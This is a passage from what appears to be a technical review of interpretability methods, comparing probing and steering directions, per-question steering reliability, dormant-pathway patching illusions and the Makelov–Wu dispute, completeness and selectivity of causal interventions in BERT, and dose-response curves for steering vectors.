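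Trained models show a similar gap. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, within a family of directions, the best one for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best one for probing. This held in all six of its main comparisons and in 59 of 60 comparisons across layers for truthfulness and sentiment. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later computation. Median probe accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. Ordinary probes evidently give weight to parts of the activation that have little effect on the output.

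Steering along some probe directions has almost no effect on a model's output. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) fitted a probe that predicted how errors spread through a model's written reasoning, then steered along its direction in 11,556 generations. The type of behaviour did not change at any steering strength, and random directions had equally little effect. For one type, none of 726 generations changed, which puts the true rate of change below about 0.4%. For another type, the sample was too small to tell whether steering had an effect.

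*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predicted whether a model would give in and change its answer. The directions, from three models, had probe scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Even the weakest predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance, but only ablating the strongest had an effect, reducing changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that probe quality predicts causal relevance. Three models are little evidence for this, and the example above shows that even a direction with a perfect probe score can have no effect.

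*Lagged Coupling* (2026) defends adding a fixed probe direction as a test of whether a "direction good for reading is good for writing". This is a fair test of that assumption, but the paper also concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. A null result is harder to interpret for that conclusion, because the probe may have used correlated noise, as in the example, while the network was already using the concept along another direction.

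Probing and steering can still work best at the same layer. Lee and colleagues report that they did in *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025), which studied six behaviours. This doesn't imply that the same direction is best for both, since all three directions in the example belong to the same layer.

### Steering measured one input at a time

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. In each question, one option shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other doesn't. For each dataset, they used contrastive activation addition, which takes the mean difference between activations at the two answer tokens as the steering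 vector.

They then added this vector at the last token of held-out questions, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiplier, they recorded the logit of the option that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other option. The slope of the best-fitting line through the seven differences is the question's steerability. If it is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and the question is "anti-steerable". Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

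Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B, comparing the logit difference with and without the steering vector. The logit difference moved the wrong way for about a third of all questions, and for 3% to 50% of questions depending on the dataset. The average effect was still positive for all seven kinds of prompt they used to compute the vectors.

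When a steering vector pushes about half the questions in each direction, it may have no systematic effect and shift each question only slightly, or it may strongly shift one half as intended and the other half the opposite way. Tan and colleagues found that datasets with low median steerability often had two separate clusters of questions. In some cases one cluster had steerability below zero, which suggests that the vector had a real opposite effect on those questions.

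Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors with new prompts asking the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new ones too, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

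Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences in how well the methods worked. The original studies of these methods had used only a handful of models.

### What predicts a reversal

One predictor of steerability is the answer's label. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the answer showing the behaviour, but the same vector often worked better for one letter than the other. For example, the vector for accepting correction worked better with "B", and the one for self-awareness worked better with "A". They found a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation in steerability in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

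Balancing the labels doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a unit step shifts the logit difference by 0.5 towards the behaviour and by 0.8 towards "B". The total effect is +1.3 when "B" shows the behaviour and −0.3 when "A" does. With equal numbers of each, the average is +0.5, which looks like moderate success at steering the behaviour.

Braun and colleagues found two measures that help identify, without any steering, the datasets on which steering will be unreliable. For the first, they took the difference between the two activations for each training question and computed its cosine similarity with the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. Datasets with higher similarities had larger effects and fewer reversals. The second is how much the two groups of activations overlap along the steering vector, and datasets with less overlap showed the same pattern. The study did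 not use either measure to predict which questions within a dataset would reverse.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2026) attributes the unreliability to behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly, which one vector approximates badly. Scattered activation differences fit this explanation, but they would also appear if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction, a possibility that Tan and colleagues raise. The effect of steering also depends on the later layers, so even if all the activation differences were identical, adding their average could have opposite effects on two questions with different gradients.

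Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from different kinds of prompt. The vectors performed about equally well, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. For small steps, a vector's effect depends only on its inner product with the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same effect, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1. As with probes, a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two steering vectors have different effects.

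### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Even an intervention that works consistently can mislead researchers about how the model normally computes its output. Patching along a unit vector v copies one input's reading into another input's activation:

patched h_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

Even if the model then responds to input B as if it had some property of input A, the model may not store that property along v. Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

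Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been changed to 5, even though the patch does not change the third unit. The difference in the disconnected unit determines the size of the patch, which affects the output through the dormant unit.

To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They trained one direction in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer, each to reverse the position information when patched. The table shows how much each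 patch reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the researchers patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the relevant later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching all the neurons slightly favoured the right name. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect than the original even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The trained directions also worked on new names and sentence templates. A direction can therefore have a consistent effect on held-out inputs even if the model doesn't normally use it.

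MLP neurons are especially prone to this because they have many disconnected directions. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Much of the information in the residual stream remains linearly readable in the neurons after GELU, including in those dimensions. Patching the residual stream is safer because every earlier contribution to that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

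### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects an "illusion" and regard them as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They first argue that removing the disconnected part also makes the third unit of the toy network look illusory. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6, so the test ranks the misleading direction above the faithful one.

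They are wrong that rescaling the remaining part to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the problem worse. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, because both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives 5. But both directions then pass the test, so the test can't distinguish them in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

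Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. But a patch can halve the logit gap without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component is significant if patching it consistently closes half the gap. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where the patch changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases in both studies.

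The third objection concerns a further experiment, which changed GPT-2 XL's answers about facts, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts. This is a good reason to treat the result as a per-input claim. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used held-out sentences.

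Much of the dispute is about what to call the effect. A dormant pathway can be used to change the output if it works on the relevant inputs, but showing how the model computes its normal output requires further evidence, such as the comparison with the whole activation.

### How complete and selective an intervention is

An intervention can also fail by changing the target property only partly, or by changing other properties as well. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call avoiding the first failure completeness and avoiding the second selectivity. They tested BERT, a model that fills in masked words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of "keys", which shouldn't affect the verb.

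They measured both properties with separate validation probes, trained on data where the two were independent. Completeness is one minus the distance between the target probe's output after the edit and the intended output. If an edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is one minus the change in the other probe's output, as a fraction of the largest possible change. Reliability combines them:

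reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

The table shows four of the six methods at BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
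| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same linear classifiers, so the large gap between them comes from the type of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that removing grammatical number creates activations unlike those the model normally produces, since every English subject is either singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so their readings may be wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about ablation experiments generally.

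In BERT, the linear method was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, and nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in earlier layers. Other studies found that linear steering worked best in middle layers, but they used different models and properties.

High completeness doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. In the example with correlated features, a step along (1, −1) can completely reverse a perfect probe's reading without changing the output. Canby and colleagues therefore also measured BERT's accuracy on the verbs and found that more reliable edits generally reduced this accuracy more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M.

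Checking a single side property, such as the number of "keys", can't reveal everything an edit might disturb. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that steering one behaviour could severely affect others. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so an edit that is selective in one model may have side effects in another.

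### Step size and dose-response curves

Whether a steering vector appears to work can also depend on its strength. For an input with activation x, the effect of a step of size t along v is

E(t) = f(x + tv) − f(x).

A small step tests the derivative, but a larger one can leave the region where the linearisation holds, as in the small GELU networks. Plotting E(t) against t for each input gives a dose-response curve.

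*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered models towards various personas at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the intended trait usually grew stronger and then weaker, while the coherence and relevance of the text fell steadily, approaching zero at high strengths. A drop in the trait at high strength may therefore mean that the model is producing nonsense, which only a separate measure of coherence can show. A few traits, mostly in formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

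Random vectors are a useful control because a large enough push in any direction can change the output. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors for reducing sycophancy with ten random ones. In a Gemma model, the effect of vectors for critical personas was already distinguishable from that of random vectors at a strength of 1,000, and it was largest at 2,000. In a Qwen model, the effect changed more steeply with strength, and some conditions degraded at 500. The effect of the random vectors also changed with strength, so the control has to use the same strengths as the vector being tested.

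*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that responses were not proportional to the steering dose, so the fitted slope depends on which doses researchers use. The slope also becomes uninformative once the effect reaches a ceiling. The paper instead compares settings by how far the dose-response curve shifts along the dose axis, which indicates how much more steering one setting needs to produce the same effect as another.

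Whether a question counts as anti-steerable can depend on how its curve is summarized. Suppose the effect at multiplier t is E(t) = −0.2t + 0.5t². Tan and colleagues' seven multipliers are symmetric around zero, so the squared term doesn't affect the fitted slope. That slope is −0.2, so they would call the question anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues mostly used a multiplier of 1, where the effect is +0.3, so they would count the same question as a success. Both results fit the curve, because the vector lowers the score for multipliers between 0 and 0.4 and raises it for larger ones.

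Curves for individual inputs would show where each response starts to bend, whether it changes sign, and how many inputs move the wrong way at each strength, none of which an average curve can show. Suppose each input's answer switches abruptly at its own threshold strength, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The share of switched answers then rises linearly with strength over that range, even though no input responds linearly.
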